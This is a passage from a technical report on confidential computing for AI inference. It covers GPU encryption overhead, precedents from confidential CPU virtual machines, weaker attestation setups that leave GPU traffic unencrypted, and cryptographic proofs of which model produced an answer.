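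NVIDIA's large model lost 1.0–7.5% on adapted SGLang, so even perfect hardware could recover no more than that on a well-tuned server. An unmodified server has far more to gain. TEE-I/O could therefore matter more for making ordinary software fast without patches, which attestation needs to become the default, than for improving the best results.

Some losses would remain with TEE-I/O. It covers the link between the CPU and its devices, so it wouldn't restore the NVLink bandwidth that encryption takes up or the switches' ability to add partial results. Moving encryption into hardware also might not remove the time added to kernel launches, because Verma and Drean found that most of it came before the encryption step. They do expect NVIDIA to be able to fix it. Operators would still have to boot confidential VMs, approve updates and keep attestation working, with one more set of compatible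 versions to maintain.

### Confidential CPU machines as a precedent

Confidential VMs without GPUs have been on the market much longer. Google began renting them in 2020, and Microsoft offers AMD-based ones in 57 regions, so scarcity now does little to explain why some customers don't use them.

Confidential computing on CPUs has moderate overhead. The ETH researchers measured a throughput loss of 6–11% when they ran a language model inside Intel TDX on one CPU. This is a demanding test because the model constantly reads from memory. The surcharge can also be small. On Google's confidential H100 machine, the CPU and memory account for only about $0.12 of the $1.10 hourly surcharge. When AWS introduced AMD SEV-SNP in 2023, it set the fee at 10% of the on-demand price.

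This combination has not made confidential VMs the default. On all three clouds, customers still have to select the feature when they create a machine. None of the three appears to publish the share of its VMs that are confidential, so it's impossible to say how common they have become. It is also hard to tell which reasons keep customers from selecting the feature. Some may avoid the surcharge, others may need a feature that confidential VMs lack, and many may trust their cloud provider or never have heard of the option.

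AWS's Nitro system is a more encouraging precedent, because customers got its protection without asking for it or paying a separate fee. But the attestation AWS later added is still optional, and a customer who never requests the evidence gains nothing from it.

The CPU market therefore suggests that low overhead is not enough, and that the provider also has to turn the protection on for everyone. An AI company may have stronger reasons to do so than a cloud company, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't put on a rented server, and a company that can read its users' conversations may have to hand them over. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* recounts that OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats in a copyright case brought by the New York Times. Confidential inference can't protect chats that the service stores in readable form, but it could support a service that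 never has readable copies.

### Attestation without encrypting all GPU traffic

If encryption between the CPU and GPU causes most of the performance loss, a service might try to attest its software and leave the GPU unprotected. It could do this in several ways, which differ in what the customer can still rely on.

The simplest option is an ordinary VM that proves which software image it started from, which AWS already offers for machines with GPUs. The GPU should run at normal speed, but the customer has to rely on AWS's hardware and hypervisor to keep AWS out.

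A second possibility is a confidential VM with the GPU's confidential mode off. This would protect the program and its memory on the CPU side and avoid the GPU's encrypted command channel. The CPU would still stop the GPU from reading private memory, so data would still have to be copied through a staging area. Tinfoil and Confidential.ai turned both protections on and off together, so their tests can't show how much of the slowdown this arrangement would avoid.

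An attestation report that covered only the program sending work to the GPU would give weak assurance. Whoever controls the host could read the prompt as it crossed PCIe or copy it from GPU memory. They could also change the model's weights after the VM had checked them, or replace an answer on its way back. The report would still be accurate, but the customer would have no proof of what the GPU did with the work.

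Another option is to authenticate the traffic without encrypting it. The receiver would detect any tampering, but the host could read everything. This might suit a customer with public data who only wants to be sure they get the right model. NVIDIA doesn't appear to offer this setting. It would probably save very little during decode, where the delays come mainly from launches and blocked copies rather than the cipher.

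Hopper's eight-GPU mode uses partial encryption, leaving NVLink traffic unencrypted. The saving seems modest, because large transfers between GPUs kept only about five percentage points more of their normal bandwidth than on Blackwell.

Cryptography may eventually offer a way to prove which model produced an answer without relying on protected hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents work on such proofs, in which a provider commits to a particular model and then proves that each response came from it. Anthropic gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money, and notes that users today can't reliably detect this from the output. An attested service that checks its weights can already rule out such a substitution for customers who trust the hardware.

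A proof of this kind would not by itself hide the prompt from the company running the model. It could replace attestation for a customer who cares only about getting the right model, but a hospital sending patient records would still need the GPU and its traffic protected.
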